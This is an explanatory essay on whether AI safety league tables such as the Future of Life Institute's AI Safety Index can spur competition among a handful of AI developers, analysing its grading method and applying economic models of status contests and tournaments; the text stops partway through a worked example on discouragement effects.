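# Whether league tables can drive competition among a handful of AI developers

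## What do AI safety league tables measure, and what are they meant to do?

A league table is a published list that compares named companies by score, grade or position. Newspapers and governments have long published such lists for schools, hospitals and universities. Since 2023, several research groups and nonprofits have published them for AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. These tables cover safety and responsibility: which dangers a developer tests its models for, what it has promised to do if a test finds one, and how much it tells outsiders.

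The broadest of these tables is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), or FLI Index, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, particularly from AI. FLI published the first edition in 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. The fourth edition graded nine developers and gave none of them higher than a C+.

### Ranks and absolute grades

A rank is a company's position relative to the others in the table, while an absolute grade is a mark against a fixed standard. The two can differ widely. Suppose an examiner checks three companies against a list of ten safety practices every year. Nine or ten practices earn an A, seven or eight a B, five or six a C, three or four a D, and fewer than three an F.

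| Company | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 practices: 1st, D | 8 practices: 1st, B | 6 practices: 2nd, C |
| Birch | 3 practices: 2nd, D | 7 practices: 2nd, B | 7 practices: 1st, B |
| Cedar | 1 practice: 3rd, F | 5 practices: 3rd, C | 5 practices: 3rd, C |

In year one, the top-ranked company gets only a D. Every company at least doubles its number of safety practices by year two, but the order stays the same, so the ranks alone don't show the improvement. In year three, Birch takes first place without adding any practices, because Alder has dropped two.

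If a league table ranks nine companies, one of them comes ninth even when all nine are excellent, and a company can move up only if another moves down. With absolute grades, all nine could pass or all nine could fail.

Publishers tend to offer both grades and rankings. FLI's reviewers grade against fixed standards, but FLI lists the companies in order of score and announced the July 2026 results partly by rank, saying that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and Mistral had come "dead last". A developer's press office can therefore choose whether to talk about its grade or its rank.

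### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI first selects companies by the capability of their models. For the July 2026 edition, it used the 11 April rankings from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It then considered whether each company was still investing in the most advanced systems, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one entrant. The final list had five American-owned developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese ones (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. Companies do not apply to be included and cannot get off the list by refusing to cooperate.

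FLI's staff then collect evidence on each company for 37 indicators in six domains. They kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that results would stay comparable, and added one on serious incidents and one on military use.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers, rewards for people who find flaws |
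| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and the company's record with whistleblowers |
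| Information Sharing | 10 | Published specifications of model behaviour, voluntary codes, incident reporting, stance on regulation |

The domains measure different things. Risk Assessment covers the tests a developer has run, and Safety Frameworks covers the text of its policy. Several indicators under Information Sharing record little more than whether a company signed something, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Another records whether the company answered FLI's own survey. An executive could fairly object that these two indicators reward agreement with FLI as well as care with models, though they are only two of 37 and are in the same domain.

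The evidence for the July 2026 edition runs up to 3 June. Most of it is public and comes from developers' technical reports on new models, research papers, company policies, testimony to legislatures and press investigations. To fill gaps, FLI e-mailed each company a survey, nearly half of which concerned whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. FLI's staff arrange the evidence on a grading sheet for each domain, with the companies side by side. The sheets also contain notes on Chinese regulation. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises and often look to draft laws and state standards instead, so without the notes a reviewer used to American practice might mark them down for the wrong reason.

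Seven outside experts assign the grades. The 2026 panel included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains within his or her expertise, giving each company one letter per domain and using indicators as evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) is slightly inaccurate in describing the reviewers as assigning grades across 37 indicators. FLI sets no fixed weights, so one reviewer may treat a missing whistleblowing policy as decisive while another barely counts it.

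The reviewers share a written scale for each domain. Under Information Sharing, an A requires detailed and verifiable disclosures, full cooperation with outside evaluations, and public support for stronger safety standards. An F goes to a company that "withholds or distorts safety information" and undermines regulation. The grades are absolute in the sense that the scale does not refer to what rivals do.

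FLI then converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. In July 2026, Anthropic's domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average to 2.55. FLI published 2.66, presumably because it averaged the unrounded domain scores. A B- begins at 2.7, so Anthropic's overall grade was a C+.

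Each domain supplies a sixth of the overall score, but Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so a single indicator about frameworks will usually carry more weight than one about disclosure. Strength in one domain also makes up for weakness in another. Anthropic's overall grade, for example, doesn't reveal its D+ for Existential Safety, the domain closest to FLI's founding concern. A developer that raises its grade in any one domain by a full letter gains about 0.17 points overall, so a developer that wants only a better overall grade will choose the domain that is easiest to improve.

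On the Index's website, Future of Life Institute staff list changes that each company could make to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some entries fit that description less well, such as the first on Anthropic's list, which is to restore its earlier pledge to pause development or release if its models pass a stated danger threshold.

With so few reviewers, a single grade can also change the order of companies with close scores. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one raises a company's grade by a full letter, the company's domain score rises by 0.14 and its overall score by 0.024. In July 2026 Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, so one such change could have swapped fifth and sixth place. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed. The gaps between the upper, middle and lower groups are much larger,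 so they are more reliable.

FLI acknowledges other limits. Developers decide what to publish, so its staff often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. They cannot verify what companies report and have to assume that official statements are true. FLI does not grade security around model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because developers rarely disclose their spending on it. Safety culture is hard to document and probably counts for less than it should. Benchmarks miss much of the real-world harm, such as self-harm after long conversations with a chatbot. FLI also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them set the weightings makes the grading somewhat less consistent.

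The dependence on disclosure seems the most serious of these limits for a table meant to change behaviour. A developer can raise its grade by publishing what it already does. This informs outsiders, and regulators may welcome it, but it doesn't make the models safer.

### What the other tables rate

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents for SaferAI against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34%. They give a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company can see the basis for any mark it disputes. The narrower scope allows far more detail than FLI's four indicators on the same subject, but Stelling and colleagues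 gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging its quality, and they warn that companies may not do what their documents promise.

FLI takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel does only the scoring. When the two tables agree about a company's framework, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be.

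AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed what the leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks. It was last updated in September 2025, but FLI still draws on its record of published safety research. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University first published in October 2023, scores developers on openness instead.

An early attempt to grade safety policies came the same autumn, around the British government's AI Safety Summit. The government issued 42 best practices for developers, and at its request six companies released their safety policies on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list. They gave two points for each practice a company met, one for each it might have met, and none for each it failed to meet. They then converted the total out of 84 into a letter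 grade, with 90% needed for an A and anything under 50% an F. Anthropic scored highest with 82% and Meta lowest with 48%.

Their results also show that a criterion can affect companies' grades without affecting their ranks. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data. All of them met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too loosely. These two practices affected how close the companies came to the standard but not their order, because every company got the same result on each.

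A newer kind of table tests models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced one on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It sends each model harmful requests and harmless ones on related subjects, then combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving refusals more weight. Including harmless requests prevents a model from winning by refusing everything. The firm also checks whether refusals hold up when a user tries common tricks to get around them. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which industry partners helped to identify, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

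Tests of this sort do not depend on developers' paperwork, which is an advantage over grading policies, but they do not measure most of what FLI asks about. A refusal rate does not show whether a developer would delay a profitable release, or whether an engineer could report a danger without losing her job. FLI also uses several safety benchmarks, but only as part of one domain.

### What the publishers hope for

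When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), it warned that commercial pressure can start "a race to the bottom" in which profits come before safety, and presented its regular reviews as a way "to improve incentives". A year later, FLI said it would make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who sat on the first panel, said in the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) that such projects can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches".

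"The purpose of this is not to shame anybody," Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who was then FLI's president, told IEEE Spectrum in *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024). He hoped that executives would treat the FLI Index as universities treat their own rankings. They might dislike being ranked, but they would want to do better next time if the public paid attention.

The comparison with university rankings is useful, partly because it is imperfect. University rankings cover hundreds of institutions, and applicants consult them when deciding where to study. A university that slips can lose students to many close rivals. FLI grades only nine companies, and it is much less clear who uses the safety grades to choose between them.

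Other publishers have expressed the same hope. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted their comparison to encourage a "race to the top", and also called for regulation to ensure that companies follow best practice. SaferAI's stated aims, reproduced in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, include better risk management and the "accountability of private actors". Artificial Analysis wants to help customers choose a suitable model.

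Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to work through reputation, particularly where a company's reputation affects its hiring or its relations with regulators. They also name benefits that don't depend on rivalry. If one developer already commits to outside audits, its competitors can hardly argue that such a commitment is impractical. A company can use a detailed assessment to see which gaps to fill. Regulators, investors and business customers can use the results even if the companies ignore them.

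A league table might be worth having even if it doesn't start a race to the top. A race to the top requires status competition, in which developers try to rank above their rivals because they value the standing or what it brings. It also requires them to put that effort into safety and not just into presentation.

There are three reasons to doubt that this will happen among AI developers. First, FLI graded only six developers in 2024 and nine in 2026, so each has only a handful of places to gain or lose. Second, some may not care. Four of the nine did not answer the 2026 survey, including xAI, which had answered before, though this is weak evidence of indifference and could reflect legal caution or a shortage of staff time. Third, FLI said of its July 2026 results that even the strongest companies "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations", so the developer in first place can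 truthfully advertise that it leads the industry on safety even though FLI considers its safety inadequate.

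## Why would a company work to move up a table?

Safety work takes money and time, and a rival can use that time to release a better model first. The Future of Life Institute intends its Index to counter that pressure. Without a public comparison, few outsiders can tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careful one gets little credit. Once a table ranks them, a developer gets visible credit for overtaking a rival, and one that doesn't improve may fall behind. One company's improvement then gives the others a reason to improve, without anyone having to pay or compel them.

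Status rewards appeal partly because they are cheap. *Status Incentives*, by Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, treats rewards such as "employee of the month" as costing an organisation nothing extra to hand out. Their value depends on scarcity and on a clear rule that rewards only the deserving. First place among AI developers is scarce, but the rule for awarding it is less clear, because without fixed weights an executive cannot work out in advance how much a given change would add to the company's score.

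Developers copy one another's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, hoping to start a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports 11 later adopters.

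This shows that developers watch each other, which status competition requires, but not that they were competing for a place in a table. FLI had not yet published a table in 2023, and the British government asked for safety policies that same autumn. The safeguards Anthropic had introduced on its own were also affordable. It warned that some safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action.

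### Standing as an end and as a means

Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, distinguishes two reasons people care about their position. They may value a high position for its own sake, which he calls a direct concern, or for what it brings them, which he calls an instrumental concern. For example, a job applicant wants the interviewer to think well of her because it affects her chances of being hired, but she may also care about the interviewer's opinion for its own sake.

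Within a company, the direct reason to care about rank is the pride of founders and staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company's safety work made its commercial pressure harder, and added, "I think we do more than other companies". He had left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety, so he might well hate to see Anthropic ranked below it. But a chief executive also has commercial reasons to call his company the more careful one, so the remark is only weak evidence of pride.

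Postlewaite is persuaded by an evolutionary argument that people care about rank directly. In many species, high-ranking animals get more food and mates, so a taste for rank could have spread by inheritance. But evolution is unlikely to have determined what counts as rank. Postlewaite argues that academic achievement will bring less status in a society whose brightest people choose military careers than in one where they become doctors and professors. Similarly, engineers who compete fiercely over tests of their models' capability may not care about a safety grade.

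He also explains that economists have been wary of assuming a taste for status because, with enough freedom to choose people's tastes, one can explain any behaviour. One can say that a company's founders care about rank if it raises its grade, and that they don't if it doesn't, but neither explanation helps predict what the company will do unless someone has measured beforehand how much they care.

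The instrumental concern is easier to test, because one can check what a high position brings. Postlewaite, in work with Harold Cole and George Mailath, describes a society in which people care only about what they and their children consume. If the richest women marry the richest men, families save more to improve their children's prospects, as though they cared about being richer than their neighbours. If custom instead matches partners by inherited rank, people with the same tastes have less reason to save, because wealth brings them less.

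A high place in a safety table could help an AI developer win customers, attract recruits, reassure investors or gain the trust of regulators. But a company that wants these things has a practical reason to move up the table only if a high place helps it get at least one of them.

Pride can motivate a company even if no outsider reads the table, but the motivation may fade when the founder leaves. Practical rewards can continue to motivate it after a change of chief executive, provided outsiders use the grades. Those rewards may not depend on rank, however. If a regulator trusts every company with at least a B, a developer that already has one gains no extra trust from the regulator by moving from third place to second.

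### When effort pays

In economics, a tournament is a contest that awards prizes by rank. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output, provided the workers are indifferent to risk.

Course notes from Clemson University set out the choice that each worker faces. Let W₁ be the winner's prize, W₂ the loser's prize, P the worker's chance of winning and C(m) the cost of making an effort m. The worker's expected earnings are

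P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂ − C(m).

The worker does best by adding effort until a little more would cost exactly as much as it brings:

(W₁ − W₂) × P′(m) = C′(m).

Here W₁ − W₂ is the gap between the prizes, P′(m) is the rate at which extra effort raises the chance of winning, and C′(m) is the rate at which it raises the cost. A large gap gives a company little reason to work harder if effort barely changes its chance of winning.

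For a company deciding whether to make a single improvement, the improvement is worth making if the value of the higher place, multiplied by the increase in the chance of getting it, exceeds the cost.

Suppose a company values moving up one place at 10, and an improvement that could get it there costs 3. Against a close rival, the improvement raises its chance of overtaking from 0.3 to 0.7, so the expected gain is 10 × 0.4 = 4 and the improvement is worthwhile. Against a distant rival, it raises the chance from 0.02 to 0.08, so the expected gain is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, which is less than the cost. Economists call this loss of motivation the discouragement effect. The company would have to value the place at more than 50 for the improvement to be worthwhile against the distant rival. If it placed no value on moving up, the improvement would not be worthwhile against any rival.

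The company's decision depends on the cost as well as the odds. Suppose the company could get the same small improvement in its chances against the distant rival by publishing a policy it already follows, at a cost of 0.5. It would gain 0.6, so it would publish. Publishing an existing policy can therefore be worthwhile even when the contest is too lopsided to justify new safety work.

Lazear and Rosen found that an organiser who knows contestants' abilities in advance can keep unequal contestants in the same competition by giving them handicaps, as in golf. The arrows FLI prints beside its grades are slightly similar. They show whether each company has risen or fallen since the previous edition, so a company near the bottom can earn an upward arrow without overtaking anyone, although the arrows do not affect its place.

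### Why total status is fixed

In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) analysed contests in which position is the only prize. The organiser sorts contestants into classes by performance, and a contestant's status is the number of rivals in lower classes minus the number in higher ones.

The table below applies this formula to the FLI results of July 2026. Each letter grade is a class in the third column, while the fourth has a separate class for each company, ordered by exact score.

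| Company | Letter grade | Status by letter grade | Status by exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| OpenAI | C | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| Meta | D+ | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 |
| Z.ai | D- | 3 − 4 = −1 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 3 − 4 = −1 | −2 |
| xAI | F | 0 − 6 = −6 | −4 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 − 6 = −6 | −6 |
| Mistral | F | 0 − 6 = −6 | −8 |
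| Total | | 0 | 0 |

Both columns add up to zero, as they would for any set of results, because each pair of companies contributes zero to the total. If one company is in a higher class than the other, it gains a point and the other loses one. If they share a class, neither gains nor loses.

The Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ for the same score in the accompanying text. If the C+ were correct, OpenAI's status would rise from 5 to 7. Anthropic's would fall from 8 to 7 and Google DeepMind's from 5 to 4, even though their own grades would not have changed.

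A publisher therefore cannot raise every company's status, but it can get them all to work harder. All nine companies could work twice as hard and finish in the same order. They might regard the extra effort as wasted, as neighbours might if they all bought bigger houses to impress one another. The public would disagree if the effort made AI models safer. Henderson, in *Some status games are worth playing*, attributes the general point to the economist Roger Congleton, who distinguishes wasteful status contests from those that benefit outsiders.

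### How many classes should there be?

Moldovanu and colleagues asked how to divide contestants into classes to produce the most total effort. They proved that the top class should always contain exactly one contestant, whatever the spread of abilities.

Suppose three of nine companies share the top grade. Each has six rivals below it and none above, so each has a status of 6. If the organiser then singles out the best of the three, its status rises to 8, while the other two now have one rival above them and fall to 5. This makes reaching the upper group slightly less valuable, so companies have less incentive to try. But first place now brings 3 more points of status than the places just below it, so the most able companies work harder to win it. Because effort is easier for them, the effort they add outweighs what the others withdraw.

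The best number of classes below the top depends on how ability is distributed. If high ability is fairly common, every contestant should have a separate rank. The precise condition is an increasing failure rate, which means that the density of contestants at a given ability, divided by the share with greater ability, rises with ability. If most contestants are mediocre and outstanding ability is sufficiently rare, there should be only two classes, one for the winner and one for everybody else. Many mediocre contestants then have a reasonable chance at one large prize. A rare outstanding contestant, who faces little competition, also needs a large prize to make much effort.

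For nine contestants whose abilities are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, their formula gives a total expected effort of 24, in the model's units, under a full ranking. Splitting the contestants as evenly as possible into an upper and a lower group produces 18, and singling out only the winner produces 7.2. Five classes the same sizes as FLI's five letter grades in July 2026 produce 22.8, or 95% of the effort from a full ranking. Under these assumptions, publishing exact scores beside the letters would increase effort very little.

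Moldovanu and colleagues also found that total effort rises with the number of contestants if the organiser divides them into classes in the best way. Putting newcomers in the lowest class is enough to keep total effort from falling, but adding them to the top class can reduce it, because high status becomes easier to get.

Some of the assumptions behind these results hold for FLI's grading of AI developers. Contestants in the model cannot withdraw to avoid a low rank, and neither can the companies FLI grades. The model's organiser fixes the classes before the contest begins, as FLI does with its written grading scales.

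Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI developers badly. It assumes that contestants know their own ability, meaning how easily they can improve their performance, but not their rivals', and that everyone's ability comes from the same distribution. But developers can learn much about one another's ability from their publications, and they don't start out as equals. For example, FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI would have to hire people before it could do work that Anthropic's existing staff could begin immediately.

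Moldovanu and colleagues also assume that performance equals effort, but an FLI grade depends partly on disclosure and reviewers' judgement, so careful work can go unrewarded. They also assume that every contestant wants status, so their theory is not evidence that AI developers do.

### Why broad grades can motivate better than exact scores

In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) start from a similar concern for rank but reach a different conclusion about classes. They argue that students who care mainly about their rank often work harder when graded in broad classes such as A, B and C than when given exact scores.

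Imagine one strong company and two weaker ones. The strong company scores 95 if it works and 85 if it coasts. Each of the weaker ones scores 80 if it works and 70 if it coasts. With exact scores, the strong company comes first even when it coasts, so it has no reason to work. Suppose instead that the examiner publishes only letter grades, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 75 to 89 and a C for anything lower. If the strong company coasts, it gets a B and ties with any weaker company that works, so it has to work to stay ahead. The weaker companies have a reason to work too, because one that coasts gets a C and falls behind one that works.

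The broad grade helps by hiding the lead that the strong company would have kept without trying. *Grading Exams* proves that when students differ widely in ability, the best absolute grading scheme is always coarse. This scheme awards fewer As than there are top-quality students, so even a strong student cannot be sure of an A.

The same example shows how absolute grading can work better than grading on a curve, in which the examiner fixes the number of students who get each grade. Suppose only the top company can get an A. The strong company can get it without working hard, because it still scores 85 and its rivals score 80 at best. Under the absolute scale it would have needed 90. Dubey and Geanakoplos proved that absolute grading is better than a curve if students' scores are independent, meaning that one student's luck has no connection with another's. The examiner then learns nothing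 about how hard a student worked from a classmate's score, and letting that score affect the student's grade only makes the grade more random. In an earlier version of the work, they drew the same conclusion for students whose abilities are common knowledge.

Moldovanu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two papers' findings partly to what contestants know. For their main results, Dubey and Geanakoplos assume that everyone knows everyone's ability, so a strong student can see that they would stay ahead with less effort. In *Contests for Status*, nobody can be sure of that. AI developers seem closer to the case Dubey and Geanakoplos describe, which favours broad grades. Dubey and Geanakoplos also allow for luck in the scores, which suits a table that depends on reviewers' judgement.

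The other assumptions fit AI developers less well. Each student chooses between working and shirking, whereas a developer can choose among dozens of measures, some much cheaper than others. The teacher also wants every student to work, and the students are either identical or belong to a few distinct types.

The most doubtful assumption is that developers' scores are independent. The same panel grades every developer, so a strict new reviewer or a demanding new indicator can lower all their scores at once. In 2026 FLI added one reviewer, Robert Trager, and two indicators. Developers' decisions are also connected, because some of those that weakened their pause pledges made their promises conditional on what competitors do. When scores rise and fall together for reasons outside a company's control, its rank can be a better guide to its effort than its grade, so the theoretical case for absolute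 grades is weaker for FLI than for an ordinary exam.

FLI also loses much of the benefit of broad grades, because its scale has 13 steps from A+ to F and it publishes each company's score to two decimal places. This is like printing "85" and "80" beside the two Bs in the example above. The strong company could again reduce its effort, because everyone would see that it was still ahead.

### Reaching the top or avoiding the bottom

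All these results depend on where in the table an extra place is worth most. *Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) studied this for websites that award badges to users. It used much the same contest as Moldovanu and colleagues but allowed the value of status to take many forms.

If each step up is worth more than the last, contestants strive to reach the top, and a full ranking produces at least half the effort of the best possible scheme. If each step is worth less than the last, contestants mainly want to avoid the bottom. A full ranking can then produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible effort, while a single pass mark produces at least a quarter of it. In either case, the best scheme gives individual ranks only to contestants above a certain standard and puts everyone else in a single lowest class.

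With a cut-off at D+, FLI would have ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in July 2026 and listed the other five together without ranks. Z.ai could no longer settle for beating Mistral and would need a D+ to be ranked. But the cut-off has to be within reach. At B-, all nine companies would have been unranked, and a company that thought it couldn't reach a B- would have had nothing to compete for.

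Who works hardest also depends on which places earn a prize. *Player strength and effort in contests* reports that in contests among three or more players of unequal strength, the stronger players make more effort than the weaker ones if only the winner gets a prize, and less if everyone except the loser gets one. Journalists who wrote only about which developer came last would therefore put little pressure on the leaders.

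Goel's *Optimal grading contests* (2022) comes closest to modelling the instrumental motive. In his model, employers pay people according to what their grades reveal about their ability. Like Moldovanu and colleagues, he finds that the best scheme always identifies the top performer, while how it treats the others depends on the spread of abilities. Making the middle places more valuable encourages weaker contestants, who can hope to reach them, but discourages the strongest, who can settle for second or third place with less effort.

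Goel also describes an outcome in which employers believe that grades carry no information and so pay everyone the same. Nobody then has a reason to work for a high grade, so everyone makes zero effort and the grades really do carry no information. The same could happen to a safety table if the people whose decisions matter to developers assume that its grades reflect only paperwork. Changing the grade boundaries would not help, because a high grade would still bring no reward.

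## What changes when only five to ten companies are ranked?

Outsiders can reward a good safety grade only if they hear about it, and a short table makes that more likely. A reporter can name all nine AI developers in a ranking, but only a few of 300 universities. After the July 2026 edition of the FLI Index, AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported Anthropic's first place to an international audience, and Axios named the four companies that had not answered the survey. Low-scoring companies get attention too. Fortune (2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for bad grades in the previous edition.

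Rivals are also easier to copy when there are only a few of them. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. An executive at any of the other seven companies could read both policies in a day and adapt the better one, but couldn't do the same with the policies of 300 companies.

But companies can also copy one another's reluctance. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would stop only if well-funded competitors in several countries stopped at the same time, and that none promised to go first. A developer with only a handful of serious competitors can watch them all and put off a step that would set it back until they all agree to take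 it.

### The distance to the next place

FLI averages six domain scores, so to draw level with the company above, a developer has to raise its domain scores by a combined six times the gap between their overall scores. The table shows how much each company needed in July 2026, assuming the score of the company above didn't change. A step is the difference between neighbouring marks such as C and C+. It is worth about 0.3 points, and three steps make a full letter.

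| Company | Overall score | Gap to the company above | Domain points needed | Approximate letter grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 0.38 | 2.28 | Two letters and a step |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 0.27 | 1.62 | One letter and two steps |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.69 | 4.14 | Just over four letters |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.44 | 2.64 | Two letters and two steps |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.06 | A fifth of a step |
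| xAI | 0.65 | 0.22 | 1.32 | One letter and a step |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.08 | Just over one letter |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.84 | Just under one letter |

OpenAI scores 2.28 and, by coincidence, also needs 2.28 more domain points to catch Anthropic. It could pass Anthropic by raising its Cs for Current Harms and for Governance and Accountability to Bs, and improving by one step in a third domain. Meta could improve by a full letter in four of the six domains and still finish just behind Google DeepMind.

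A company that raised its grades in two domains by a full letter before the next edition would add 0.33 to its overall score. That gain would take Google DeepMind past OpenAI if its rivals' scores stayed the same. Under the same assumption, Alibaba Cloud would pass Z.ai, and xAI would pass both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. DeepSeek would pass xAI, and Mistral would pass DeepSeek and, very narrowly, xAI. But OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai could each make the same improvement without gaining a place.

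In a longer table, the same 0.33-point gain would nearly always move a company past at least one rival. The nine scores span 2.33 points, so if they were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 0.29 apart. If 200 companies were evenly spaced over the same range, neighbours would be about 0.012 apart, and the gain would move a company past 28 rivals.

Meta has the least reason to worry about its rank. It is so far behind third place that a moderate effort would hardly change its chance of catching up, and so is unlikely to be worthwhile. It is also far enough ahead of Z.ai that it could probably do nothing for an edition and still come fourth.

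The gap above Meta is the largest in the table, and it isn't new. When the December 2025 edition came out, The American Bazaar reported that Sabina Nong of FLI described "two clusters of companies", with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front and five others behind. The competition for first place is effectively among those three.

### When one company leaves or stops trying

In a short table, one company's decline or departure can noticeably change the others' ranks. In December 2025 Alibaba Cloud came last of eight companies with a D-. In July 2026 it got the same grade but came sixth of nine. It rose two places because xAI and DeepSeek had fallen below it, and Mistral had joined the table at the bottom.

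DeepSeek may be the next to leave, since FLI kept it for only one more edition. If it left, Mistral would move up a place without changing anything, and xAI would be next to last. If Anthropic left, OpenAI would rank first with its existing C.

A company that stays in the table but ignores its grade has a different effect. If xAI, which is 0.22 behind Alibaba Cloud, made no effort to improve, Alibaba Cloud's closest active pursuer would be DeepSeek, which is 0.40 behind. Alibaba Cloud could then relax a little, while DeepSeek might try harder because xAI would be easy to overtake. Most companies in the table have just one neighbour above and one below, so losing either as an active competitor matters more than it would among hundreds.

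### How far one reviewer can move a company

A small change to one reviewer's mark could have swapped fifth and sixth place in July 2026, when Z.ai's published overall score was only 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud's. FLI's reviewers each grade only some of the domains, and FLI does not say how many grade each one. If there were four per domain and one of them raised a mark for Alibaba Cloud by 0.3, the company's score in that domain would rise by 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075 and its overall score by 0.075 ÷ 6 = 0.0125, enough to move it ahead of Z.ai.

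FLI rounds the scores, however, so the real gap could be anything up to 0.02. A change of 0.3 would not close a gap that large, but moving from F to D-, a change of 0.7, would, because it would add 0.029 to the overall score.

Z.ai's domain grades are slightly worse than Alibaba Cloud's, yet Z.ai ranks higher. The two companies have the same letter in five domains, but in the sixth, Governance and Accountability, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Converting the letters to numbers and averaging them puts Alibaba Cloud ahead, 0.68 to 0.57. Z.ai came out ahead in the ranking because FLI averages the reviewers' marks before turning them into a letter, and an F can stand for any average from zero to just under 0.7. FLI publishes only the letter for each domain, so outsiders cannot see where Z.ai gained its extra points.

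The other places are more secure. Suppose one of four reviewers grades every domain and is unusually generous to one company. This reviewer would have to raise each of Mistral's six marks by just over half a letter grade to move it past DeepSeek. Moving OpenAI past Anthropic would take one and a half letter grades in every domain, and moving Meta past Google DeepMind would take nearly three.

Noise of this size need not discourage Alibaba Cloud from trying to improve. Raising one domain by a full letter grade would add 0.17 to its score, 13 times the effect of a 0.3 change in one reviewer's grade. But with this much noise, Z.ai's current lead is almost no evidence of which company is more careful.

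### Why a strong rival might discourage the others

Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, describe Stein's model of the discouragement effect, in which several contestants compete for one prize. A contestant's chance of winning is its effort multiplied by its ability, divided by the total of the same product for everyone. If the prize is worth R and each unit of effort costs 1, the contestant's expected gain is

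R × p − x,

where p is its chance of winning and x is its effort. When all contestants choose their best effort given what the others do, each one's effort works out as

x = R × p × (1 − p).

A contestant's effort is greatest when its chance of winning is one half. If its chance is already lower than that, a stronger rival reduces both its chance and its effort. The table gives the results for a prize worth 100, first with equal contestants and then with one twice as able as each of the others.

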